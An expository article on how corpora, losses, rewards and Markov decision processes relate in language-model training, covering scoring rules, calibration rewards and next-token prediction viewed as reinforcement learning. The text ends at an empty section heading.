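# What counts as an environment for a language model

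## What are training data, environments, losses and rewards?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

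The model gets its probabilities from training on a corpus, a fixed collection of text with no scores attached. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model is trained to predict the next token. The training program shows the model the beginning of a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next in the corpus, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would get a higher probability next time. It repeats this at every position in a vast amount of text. Some predictions take more than grammar. For example, a model needs a little mathematics to complete "The square root of 4 is".

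The size of each adjustment depends on a number, the loss. For next-token prediction the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write y(w) for the correct probability of token w and q(w) for the model's. The cross-entropy is −Σ y(w) ln q(w), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Here the correct distribution has a 1 on the token that actually came next and a 0 everywhere else, so all the terms but one vanish:

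loss = −ln q(true next token)

If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The loss would be the same if the model had narrowed the choice to four equally likely tokens, including the true one. The loss is 0.11 nats for a probability of 0.9, 4.61 nats for 0.01, and zero for 1. How the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens doesn't affect the loss.

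The loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens. If two successive tokens have probabilities 0.25 and 0.5, their losses are 1.39 and 0.69 nats. The sum, 2.08, is minus the logarithm of 0.125, the probability of the pair. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly gives the aim of pretraining as maximizing the summed log-probability of the corpus. Supervised fine-tuning, a later stage that uses pairs of instructions and good responses, keeps the same formula but counts only the response tokens.

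### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by taking actions and receiving scores for them. Its usual mathematical form is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step, the agent is in some situation, called a state, and chooses an action. The environment responds with a number, called the reward, and a new state.

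A full description of a Markov decision process lists the situations and the actions the agent can take in each. It also includes a function p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that action a in situation s brings reward r and leads to situation s′. The step from s to s′ is called the transition. If the task restarts many times, the description also includes a starting distribution, which gives the probability of each starting situation. "Markov" means that each situation must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

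One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. There are two situations, battery high and battery low. In both, the robot can search for cans or wait for somebody to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3, and the next situation is battery high. Mathematically, the whole environment is a small table of situations, actions, next situations, probabilities and expected rewards.

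The agent's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. An episode is one run from a starting situation to an end. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 give a return of 0.81 when γ is 0.9, and 1 when γ is 1. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, so it may be better for the robot to recharge, even though that brings no immediate reward, because it can then fetch more cans.

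In a task called a contextual bandit, an action has no effect on which situation comes next. Imagine a row of slot machines that light up one at a time in random order, each with its own colour and its own best lever. The player sees the colour, pulls a lever and collects the payout. This amounts to a one-step environment, in which every episode is one situation, one action and one score. The player still has to learn which lever suits which colour, but never has to give up a payout now for a better position later.

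A reward differs from a cross-entropy loss in more than its sign. The reward grades what the agent did and leaves open whether something else would have been better. The loss, by contrast, depends on the token in the corpus, and the training program can compute it without the model ever choosing a token. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning. A program that also earned rewards for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. On their view a reward should state the goal and leave the method to the learner, whereas next-token prediction prescribes the very next word. (For a single token the gap is narrower than it sounds: a reward of 1 for the recorded token and 0 for every other pushes the model in the same direction as the loss.)

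### Text generation as a decision process

To apply reinforcement learning to a language model, researchers must define its situations and actions. They have two standard ways of doing this, and one prompt can illustrate both. Jurafsky and Martin use the question "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" followed by "A:". Suppose that "Charles" and "Darwin" are single tokens, and that a checking program gives 1 to the answer "Charles Darwin" and 0 to anything else.

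In the token-level formulation, each token is an action. The first situation is the prompt. The model picks "Charles", and the transition appends it, so the second situation is the prompt plus "Charles". The model then picks "Darwin", followed by the end-of-sequence token, a special token that closes the answer. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the reward in this version as zero for every token before the end-of-sequence token, which receives the score of the whole answer. The process then stays in a final situation with no further reward.

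The situation must be the whole text so far. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that has reached "quick brown". If the situation were only the word "brown", it would leave out earlier text that the continuation depends on, and the process would no longer be Markov.

In the response-level formulation, the complete answer, "Charles Darwin" with its closing token, is one action. The score follows immediately and the episode ends, so this is a one-step environment. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines both formulations and omits the transition from this one because a single exchange has no next situation.

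| | Token-level | Response-level |
|---|---|---|
| Opening situation | the prompt | the prompt |
| Actions | "Charles", "Darwin", end-of-sequence token | the complete answer |
| Transition | appends the chosen token | none |
| Rewards | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Steps in the episode | 3 | 1 |

The token-level and response-level versions have the same starting distribution, because both begin with a prompt that the training software draws from a collection. They differ greatly in the number of possible actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the model has 50,000 possible actions at each step of the token-level version. In the response-level version, every possible answer is a single action, and there are more than 10¹⁴ strings of just three tokens.

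The two versions are still the same problem when the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.6, then "Darwin" 0.9, then the end-of-sequence token 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.51. Only this answer earns the reward of 1, so the expected return is about 0.51 in both versions.

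The response-level and token-level versions differ when somebody wants to score part of an answer. Chan and colleagues criticise the response-level version because it allows no feedback on the choice of individual tokens. Their token-level method spreads the final score over the answer, giving larger shares to the tokens that received the most attention in the scoring model. Developers also often subtract a penalty at each token for drifting away from an earlier version of the model, which fits naturally into the token-level version.

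This environment is sparse compared with the robot's office. Yang and colleagues point out that its transitions involve no chance, because adding the same token to the same text always makes the same longer text. The only randomness is in the model's choices. Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025) even write in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* that the environment "corresponds to the autoregressive generation process", meaning the token-by-token writing itself. That description stops fitting once a model can run code or search the web, because the next situation then includes text that the model did not write.

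People have to design the reward. Yang and colleagues observe that the situations, actions and transitions follow naturally from the way a language model writes, while the reward function takes much more care and determines what behaviour the model will learn. The reward may come from a second model trained on human comparisons of answers, a fixed rule such as agreement with a known solution, or another language model acting as judge.

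Chan and colleagues also use the notation MDP\R for a Markov decision process without its reward function, and they put pretraining in this category. They treat a corpus as a record of situations and actions, where each situation is a stretch of text and each action is the token that came next. Next-token prediction is then behavioural cloning, the imitation of recorded choices.

### Three uses of "environment"

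Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including a robot's motors and an animal's muscles. The reward calculation is also part of the environment, even when it happens inside the agent's body, because it defines the task and the agent must not be free to rewrite it. An agent may fully understand its environment and still find the task hard, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and fail to solve it.

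The line between agent and environment has no single correct place. A driver's actions could be muscle twitches, pressure on the accelerator, or decisions about where to go, and the environment is different in each case. For a language model, an action can be a single token or a whole response, as in the token-level and response-level formulations. In both, the model controls neither the supply of prompts nor the checking program.

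Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, use "environment" more broadly. In a 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, Richard Ngo asked how easily training would produce general intelligence, starting from "a training environment or dataset", a training algorithm, an optimiser and a class of models. Under the "easy paths" hypothesis, many environments would lead to general intelligence, whereas under the "hard paths" hypothesis few would, and designers would have to find the special features that matter. His examples included games such as chess and StarCraft, and the comments on the post were largely about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had learned from a corpus.

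Grouping games with text suited Ngo's argument, which distinguished between what a model learns from its training material and what its designers build into its architecture. Games and text corpora are both training material. In the same discussion, he asked whether better environments would help, and made the question more concrete by wondering whether annotating GPT-3's corpus for good and bad reasoning would bring existing methods closer to general intelligence.

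Engineers in 2026 usually use "environment" to mean a product. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people at AI laboratories and the start-ups that supply them. The environments they describe include a copy of a travel website, a spreadsheet program or a code repository, often packaged in a software container so that customers can run many copies. Barber and Denain cite a price of about $20,000 for a simple website replica, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. Exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

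In this trade, a "task" is a prompt together with a grader, the program or model that scores the attempt. A single environment may support hundreds of tasks. Barber and Denain say that the terms are not standardised. They note that in traditional reinforcement learning the environment includes the reward function and the distribution of starting situations, and a task is just one starting situation. They also remark that most maths problems need no environment, because the model has no tools to use, but by Sutton and Barto's definition a maths problem with a program that checks the answer already has a one-step environment.

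Whether a corpus can be an environment depends mostly on where the score belongs and whether anything responds to the model's actions. It depends little on whether the environment comes in a container or exactly where the agent ends. Reinforcement learning theorists put the scoring rule inside the environment, while engineers attach it to the task. Ngo could speak of training on a dataset without saying where the loss came from, although the text itself contains no scores. A copied website changes when the model clicks a button, and in the token-level process each token the model picks becomes part of the next situation. During pretraining, the next situation comes from the corpus, regardless of what the model would have written.

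## What must be added to data before it is an environment?

To turn a corpus of strings into an environment, someone has to decide where each situation ends, which outputs the model may give there, what score each output receives, and how often each situation comes up. These four decisions are enough for a one-step environment.

For example, a quiz file might have twenty lines. Seven read "Capital of Australia? Canberra", three read "Capital of Australia? Sydney", which is wrong, and ten read "Capital of France? Paris". If each word and each question mark is one token, and an end-of-line token closes every line, the vocabulary has nine tokens.

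A score mapping is an explicit rule that assigns a loss or a reward to outputs in situations. The quiz file is compatible with many of them, including these five:

| Score mapping | Situation | Output | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss on every token | any beginning of a line | a probability for each token | match the file's frequencies at every position |
| Next-token loss on answer tokens only | a line up to the question mark or beyond | a probability for each token | match the file's frequencies after the question mark, and do anything before it |
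| Loss on a masked word | a line with the country hidden | a probability for each token | "Australia" beside Canberra or Sydney, "France" beside Paris |
| Reward for a correct answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | a question | a complete answer | always "Canberra" for Australia and "Paris" for France |
| Reward for brevity (minus 1 for each token before the end of the line) | a question | a complete answer | end the line at once |

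With next-token loss on every token, the best policy gives "Australia" and "France" a probability of one half each after "Capital of". After "Capital of Australia?" it gives "Canberra" 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3. Its average loss is about 1.00 nats per line, 0.69 from the country and 0.31 from the city. Lines sampled from this policy look like the lines in the file, including the ones with mistakes.

If only answer tokens count toward the loss, as in supervised fine-tuning, the best answers stay the same, but predictions of the question tokens no longer affect it. A model could give "Paris" a probability of 0.99 as the first word of every line without increasing its loss.

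Masking changes which words the model can use for a prediction. When it predicts from left to right, the two possible countries are equally likely, and the best policy has a loss of 0.69 nats on the country. When the country is masked and the city is given, the country is certain, so the best policy has a loss of zero on it. That policy doesn't need to be able to answer questions. If the city were masked instead, the probabilities would again be 0.7 and 0.3.

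The reward for a correct answer needs a fact that the file doesn't settle, because its lines give different answers. A majority vote over the ten lines about Australia gives the right answer here, and so does an atlas, but if seven of the lines had read "Sydney", only the atlas would. The reward for brevity doesn't use the recorded answers, and an empty answer scores highest. If the designer also requires at least one word, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "of" score equally, so the best answer under this reward depends on which outputs the designer permits.

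The frequency of each situation has not mattered so far, because a policy that can treat every situation separately can be the best in all of them at once. But suppose a very small model cannot tell the two countries apart and must give one answer to both questions. If the questions are equally common, always answering "Canberra" and always answering "Paris" each earn 0.5 on average under the reward for correct answers. If four in five questions are about Australia, "Canberra" earns 0.8 and "Paris" 0.2. Real corpora contain far more situations than a model can treat separately, so the weight of each source in the training mix affects what the model learns. If a situation has zero weight, the model's responses to it are never scored in training, whatever the reward formula.

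### The same target under different scores

Two mappings can aim at the same token and still favour different policies. After "Capital of Australia?", the recorded token is "Canberra" 70% of the time. Let q be the model's probability for "Canberra", with the remaining 1 − q on "Sydney". The expected cross-entropy loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

Now replace the loss with a reward. The model samples one token and receives 1 if it matches the line that the training program drew, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is

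0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The loss has its minimum at q = 0.7. The reward rises in a straight line all the way to q = 1.

| Probability of "Canberra" | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cross-entropy loss (lower is better) | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.765 | infinite |
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Expected reward (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

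A model that answers at 70/30 earns an average reward of 0.58, while one that always says "Canberra" earns 0.70. Raising q, the probability of "Canberra", from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the loss by 0.05 nats on the "Canberra" lines but raises it by 0.69 nats on the "Sydney" lines, so the average loss rises even though "Canberra" lines are more common. The same change raises the expected reward by 0.05 on 70% of the lines and lowers it by 0.05 on 30%, and an increase in q gives a net gain like this from any starting value. Both scores favor the given answer on any single line, but over all the lines the loss is lowest at q = 0.7 and the reward is highest at q = 1.

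*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) states a general result for sequences, which is that a system scored by its number of correct predictions does best by always naming the most probable symbol. This behaviour is right for an exam but wrong for a model whose probabilities people want to use, or whose samples should be as varied as the corpus.

### Proper scoring rules

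Statisticians have a name for scores that behave like the cross-entropy loss. A scoring rule S(q, i) gives a number to a list of predicted probabilities q when the outcome turns out to be i. Write p for the true probabilities. The rule is proper if no prediction has a better expected score than the truth:

Σ pᵢ S(q, i) ≤ Σ pᵢ S(p, i) for every q

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only q = p maximizes the expected score. Higher scores are better here, so the cross-entropy loss corresponds to the logarithmic score, S(q, i) = ln qᵢ. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) list two other classic examples in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. The Brier score, in the form used in the table above, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, with 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for the rest. The spherical score is the predicted probability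 of the token that occurred, divided by the Euclidean length of the vector of predicted probabilities.

The logarithmic score is the only proper scoring rule that depends solely on the probability of the outcome that occurred. The Brier score also depends on the probabilities of all the outcomes that did not occur. For a passage of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ of these, which is why, as Shao and colleagues explain, language modelling has relied almost entirely on the logarithmic score. They instead applied the other rules to one token at a time, so the number of outcomes is only the size of the vocabulary. If every next-token probability is right, the probability of the whole passage is right too. They report that changing the loss, with all other settings kept the same, could substantially improve translation and summarisation, and that the gains carried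 over to instruction tuning of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Strictly proper rules all have the same best policy, but they penalize departures from it very differently. Shao and colleagues give an example with 100 possible tokens, where the target probability is 0.901 for one token and 0.001 for each of the other 99. A model that puts all its probability on the most likely token has an expected logarithmic score of minus infinity, compared with −0.78 for the correct probabilities. Its expected spherical score is 0.9010, compared with 0.9011 for the correct probabilities. Training with the spherical score would therefore barely push the model toward the correct probabilities for the rare tokens, although in theory they are part of the only optimum.

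A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is not a proper scoring rule for the model's probabilities. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes it as an objective for accuracy and predicts that the resulting model will be overconfident. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, also note that rewarding correctness alone does not penalise overconfidence.

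Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this by training on the same questions with two different rewards. They took 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and for some of them removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that the model had good reason to be unsure. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model received 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Another also had to state a confidence c between 0 and 1, and its reward was

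correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. Accuracy was nearly the same, 63.0% with the plain reward and 62.1% with the combined one. The calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, was 0.37 with the plain reward and 0.03 with the combined one. On six other collections of questions the original model had an error of 0.40. The plain reward raised it to 0.46 and the combined reward lowered it to 0.21.

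The comparison somewhat favours the combined reward, because the researchers asked the plain-reward model for its confidence only at test time. A separate model trained to predict whether the plain-reward model's answers were correct also reduced the calibration error, from 0.37 to 0.07. Calibration can therefore come from outside the policy, but this requires running a second model.

The choice of the squared term also matters. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of c = p, the expected reward is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues warn that a logarithmic term would remove this incentive, even though the logarithmic score is strictly proper for the confidence. An answer with an even chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with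 a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

*Narrow Decision Models* discusses another way to repair the reward, which doesn't require the model to state its confidence. This reward subtracts the probability the model gave to the option it chose. In the quiz, suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1. Choosing "Canberra" then gives an average reward of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and choosing "Sydney" gives 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so training moves the model back towards 70/30, where both averages are zero. This works if the training program treats the subtracted probability as a fixed number when it computes each adjustment, and the average adjustment is then exactly half of what the Brier score would give.

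*SanSi* (2026) compares a reward of this kind with an ordinary supervised loss for training a model that chooses among listed options. Across three runs, accuracy was 71.6% to 71.7% with the reward and 71.3% to 72.6% with the supervised loss. Calibration error was lower with the reward in all three runs, for example 0.071 against 0.100. Three runs are few, but the results fit the theory that the model's probabilities depend on whether the scoring rule is proper, and that a reward can be as good as a loss in that respect.

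### What the score reveals

Scores also differ in how much information they give the learner about outputs the model did not try. The feedback is full when the training program reads "Canberra" as the next token in the file, because the program then has the value of all nine tokens, 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for the rest. If the model instead answers "Sydney" to a hidden examiner and receives a 0, the feedback is partial. The learner can rule out "Sydney", but eight tokens remain possible, or 49,999 with a realistic vocabulary of 50,000.

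The kind of feedback a learner gets depends on which answers can be scored, regardless of whether the score is called a loss or a reward. A developer who holds the answer key could score all nine tokens at once, which reaches the same optimum as sampling a single answer but without the noise. *Narrow Decision Models* recommends reinforcement learning for cases where nobody can see more than the result of the action taken. In its example, an office sends each incoming message to one unit, and the result shows whether that unit was the right one but not which other unit would have been.

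Partial feedback also gives an agent a reason to explore. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses 0 or 1. Each choice always returns the same number, from 1 to 4, and the agent's goal is to receive low numbers. Before the first try, both choices have an expected value of 2.5. The agent picks 0 and gets a 2. Because 2 is lower than 2.5, an agent that considers only the next number will keep picking 0 and never find out whether the other choice would have returned a 1. In sequence prediction, the agent sees the true symbol whatever it predicted, so making the best prediction at each step is already optimal.

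A designer must also decide whether to score situations alone or pairs of a situation and an output. Suppose somebody rates the situation "Capital of Australia?" at 0.9 because it is a good quiz question. Every answer then gets the same 0.9, so every policy scores the same. A score on situations can guide a policy only if outputs affect which situations come next, as in chess, where a score for a winning position rewards the moves that lead there. When the situations come from a fixed corpus, the designer has to score the pairs.

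This distinction is easy to miss with text because the same string can be either one. The line "Capital of Australia? Sydney" could be a passage the model reads, or a question followed by the model's answer. If an editor marks the line as poor, the mark becomes a score for the answer "Sydney" only after someone specifies where the situation ends and the output begins.

### Hutter's construction

Hutter's theory of universal AI is based on a loop in which the agent produces an output and the environment returns an observation and a reward. To show how general this loop is, he reformulated several familiar problems in terms of it, including sequence prediction and supervised learning.

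Sequence prediction starts with a string of zeros and ones. In each cycle the agent's output counts as a prediction of the next bit, and the environment returns a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an incorrect one. The observation can be empty, because the agent can work out the bit from its prediction and the reward. For example, a reward of 0 after predicting a one means the bit was zero. If the agent knows the true probabilities, its best policy is to predict the more likely bit each time. Its expected total reward over m cycles is m minus the expected number of errors, so maximising expected reward is the same as minimising expected errors.

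This construction turns prediction into an environment that rewards correct guesses, so Hutter's agent would always answer "Canberra" in the quiz. To use the cross-entropy loss instead, the designer would have to make the agent output a probability for each possible token, and reward it with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true token. The best output after "Capital of Australia?" would then be 0.7 for "Canberra" and 0.3 for the other answer.

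In the supervised version, the environment presents pairs such as an object and its name, and sometimes a pair with the second part missing. Hutter compares this to pointing at objects and telling a child "this is a tree", and later pointing at another tree and asking what it is. The agent receives 1 if its answer completes the pair correctly and 0 otherwise. Besides the pairs, the question format and the reward, Hutter adds the probability distribution of the examples and questions "to complete the description of the environment". For the quiz file, this distribution determines how often each country comes up.

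He then asks how fast an agent could learn if it saw only questions and rewards, without the answered examples. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the correct pairs. With answered examples, the agent can learn the pairs from its observations, usually at much more than one bit per cycle. It needs the rewards only to learn that it should answer questions in the way the examples do, which takes a small, fixed amount of information. Without the examples, all K bits must come through the rewards. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so the agent needs at least K cycles.

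In practice it would often need many more, because early successes are rare. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, each reward carries only about 0.08 bits on average. Hutter therefore advised trainers, in his 2000 paper, to begin with simple tasks and to reward roughly the better half of the outputs, which brings each reward close to a full bit. He also wrote that an agent could in principle learn chess from a reward for winning, but that showing it sensible moves from example games is more practical.

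Hutter also compares the proven limits on errors in sequence prediction for his universal agent and for a pure predictor. The agent starts with no knowledge of the sequence and considers every program that might generate it. If the shortest such program has K bits, the limit on the agent's errors is proportional to 2ᴷ, which is about a million for 20 bits. The limit for a pure predictor grows only in proportion to K, because its proof eliminates half of the candidate programs with every error, while an error by the agent may eliminate only one. Hutter suspected that the agent's weak limit came from the method of proof, since he could not construct a sequence on which the agent did so badly. With only two symbols, the reward reveals the right answer even after a wrong guess. The argument about missing examples is more serious for language, where a wrong guess leaves thousands of possible tokens.

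Turning a dataset into an environment therefore loses information only when the answers are removed from the observations and the model has to learn them from the reward.

### Does the word then mean anything?

One objection is that this makes everything an environment. Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) claims that most if not all AI problems fit his framework easily. A mapping is also easy to write down. If every output in every situation scores 0, the quiz file is formally an environment, and so is a telephone directory or a table of random digits. All policies are equally good in such an environment, and calling the directory an environment is uninformative.

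The objection succeeds against the bare statement that a corpus is an environment. It fails once someone states the mapping, because a stated mapping rules policies out. Given the quiz file and the reward for correct answers, a policy that says "Sydney" three times in ten is a poor one, and given next-token loss it is exactly right. People can check such claims, and they can disagree about them. (Whether a score is enough when the model's outputs have no effect on later situations is a separate dispute about the word.)

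The task comes partly from the data and partly from the mapping, in proportions that vary. The reward for brevity does not use the recorded answers at all. The reward for correct answers takes the questions from the file and the answer key from an atlas or a vote. The rule for next-token loss fits on one line and works for any corpus, so nearly everything specific in the best policy comes from the text. This is probably why people who discuss pretraining can speak of a dataset as if it were the whole task, since the missing rule is short and they all have the same one in mind.

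Even then they may disagree about the details. *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?* is a discussion on the forum LessWrong about what GPT-3's training optimised. The opening post offers four candidates: predict the next word; predict it assuming the text is typical of the internet in 2019; predict it for a random sample from the training dataset, using OpenAI's sampling weights; or predict it for only the parts of the dataset that GPT-3 saw, with the weights corrected to match. One reply chose the weighted sample. Another called this the wrong question and said people should ask what reasons the developers have to expect the training to produce one kind of model rather than another.

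All four candidates use the same formula and would give the same loss to any passage that GPT-3 saw in training. They differ in which situations count and how much weight each one gets, including whether a prompt from outside the dataset has a score at all. Neither OpenAI's choice of next-token loss nor the text settled that.

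## Is next-token prediction a form of reinforcement learning?

In the quiz file, the cross-entropy loss and a reward of 1 for a correct guess had different best policies. But another reward gives exactly the same training adjustments as the cross-entropy loss. Several papers therefore describe next-token prediction, or fine-tuning with the same loss, as a special case of reinforcement learning.

### The policy gradient for a single token

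The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, lists how fast that quantity changes as each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers) changes. A small step along the gradient increases the quantity.

Take one situation and treat the choice of one token as a complete episode. Write π(a) for the model's probability of token a, and r(a) for the reward that token brings. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(a) r(a)

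with the sum running over the vocabulary. If the rewards don't depend on the parameters, only the probabilities change during training, so

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

To use this formula directly, the training program would need the reward of every token, and usually it sees only the reward of the token the model picked. A rule from calculus helps here. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇ ln π(a). Substituting this gives the policy gradient:

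∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ ln π(a)

The right-hand side is an average over tokens that the model itself picks. The program can estimate it by letting the model pick a token, computing ∇ ln π for that token, and multiplying by the reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains ∇ ln π as a direction that makes the chosen token more likely and the reward as a measure of how good the choice was.

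Next-token prediction increases ln π(x), where x is the token that actually came next. Its gradient, ∇ ln π(x), has the same form as the policy gradient if the rewards are

r(a) = 1/π(x) for a = x, and 0 for every other token

Only the term for x is left in the sum, and its factors π(x) and 1/π(x) cancel. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *Diversity or Precision?* and call 1/π(x) the intrinsic reward of cross-entropy. The wrong tokens receive no penalty, and their probabilities fall only because all of them must add up to 1 with the probability of x.

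If the model gives the true token a probability of 0.1, it would pick that token one time in ten and receive a reward of 10. At a probability of 0.5, it would receive a reward of 2 half the time. The larger reward exactly offsets the lower chance of picking the token. A fixed reward of 1 doesn't, so its expected gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by π(x), the probability the model gives the true token. The table shows the effect on the true token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

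| Probability of the true token | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward that reproduces cross-entropy | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| Push on the logit under cross-entropy, 1 − π(x) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Push on the logit under the plain reward, π(x)(1 − π(x)) | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Cross-entropy changes the model most when the model assigned the true token a low probability. The plain reward hardly changes the model in that case, because the model almost never picks the token.

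### A reward that depends on the policy

The derivation assumed that the rewards don't depend on the parameters, but 1/π(x) does. Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore include a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the reward as a fixed number while computing each adjustment. Without it, the expected reward is π(x) × 1/π(x) = 1 for every policy that gives the true token nonzero probability, so the gradient is zero. In an environment that actually gave this reward, none of these policies would be better than another.

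In a Markov decision process, the reward depends on the state, the action and chance. Here the same answer to the same question could earn one model a reward of 10 and another a reward of 2, depending on how likely each model was to give it. The reward also changes during training as the model improves.

A fixed reward for each token cannot replace this changing reward. Suppose the model answers "Canberra" with probability q and "Sydney" with probability 1 − q, and each answer has a fixed average reward. The expected reward is then a straight line in q, so it is either highest at one end or the same everywhere. Cross-entropy instead has its optimum between the ends, at q = 0.7. The changing reward has the same optimum because the average reward is 0.7/q for "Canberra" and 0.3/(1 − q) for "Sydney". At q = 0.9 these are 0.78 and 3, so training makes "Sydney" more likely. At q = 0.7 both are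 1, so on average training leaves q unchanged.

One way to keep the reward fixed is to stop treating the tokens as the model's own choices. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning this way: every recorded response has a reward of +1 and comes from a fixed distribution independent of the model. This is off-policy learning, in which the learner trains on choices it did not make. Training then maximises the log-probability of the rewarded text, rather than the expected reward of the model's choices.

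### The whole distribution as the action

The reward function can also stay fixed if the action is the model's entire list of next-token probabilities, as in the variant of Hutter's construction where the reward is the logarithm of the true token's probability. Two models that give the true token the same probability then receive the same reward, however much training each has had.

If the action is the model's whole probability distribution over the next token, next-token prediction is a one-step environment with an ordinary reward function. The set of actions is continuous, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each action has 49,999 numbers that can vary freely. Exploring such a space by trial and error would be very slow.

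But the learner doesn't need to explore, because the true token determines the reward that every possible distribution would have received. The program can also directly calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the reward, without the sampling that policy-gradient methods rely on.

### Changing the reward during pretraining

Wu, Wang and colleagues used the token-level version to design new pretraining losses. For the true token, they replaced the reward 1/π(x) with

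(1/π(x)) raised to the power (1 − π(x))^β

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. A negative β increases the reward and makes the model concentrate more probability on the true token, while a positive β reduces the reward and leaves the probabilities more spread out. The rewards for the tested values of β are as follows.

| Probability of the true token | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
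| β = −0.25 | 10.6 | 2.28 | 1.21 |
| β = 0 (cross-entropy) | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| β = 0.5 | 8.9 | 1.63 | 1.03 |

They also gave wrong tokens positive or negative rewards. One setting subtracted 0.1 for any token outside the model's 100 most probable, to discourage very unlikely continuations. Another added 0.1 for wrong tokens within the top 100, to keep some probability on plausible alternatives.

The researchers trained two dense models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and three mixture-of-experts models, with 5, 10 and 20 billion parameters, of which 0.3, 0.5 and 1 billion were active for each token. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens. The models with 4, 10 and 20 billion parameters were then trained on another 100 billion tokens that included more reasoning material, and finally with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

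Perplexity, a measure of prediction error based on the cross-entropy loss, ended up similarly low under all settings. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the benchmark average after pretraining was 31.41 with β = −0.25, 31.55 with ordinary cross-entropy and 31.08 with β = 0.5. These differences are too small to favour any setting. In the second stage, β = −0.25 consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy on knowledge and reasoning tasks.

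After later reinforcement learning, the 4- and 10-billion-parameter models did better with β = −0.25 than with β = 0.5 on average accuracy, on majority votes over 128 answers, and on the chance of at least one correct answer in 64. The researchers say people would expect the opposite, since more spread-out probabilities should give a model more varied attempts to learn from. With β = 0.5, the model's probabilities quickly became concentrated on a few tokens during reinforcement learning, and its answers became much shorter. The penalty for very unlikely tokens gave the best results on the 10-billion-parameter model.

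These experiments show that thinking of the loss as a reward can suggest useful changes to it, even if pretraining itself isn't reinforcement learning. Wu, Wang and colleagues note that their reward for the true token is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary loss by a weight that depends on π(x). The training text still comes from the corpus, and the program can compute the reward of every token without sampling one from the model.

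### Fine-tuning with an implicit reward

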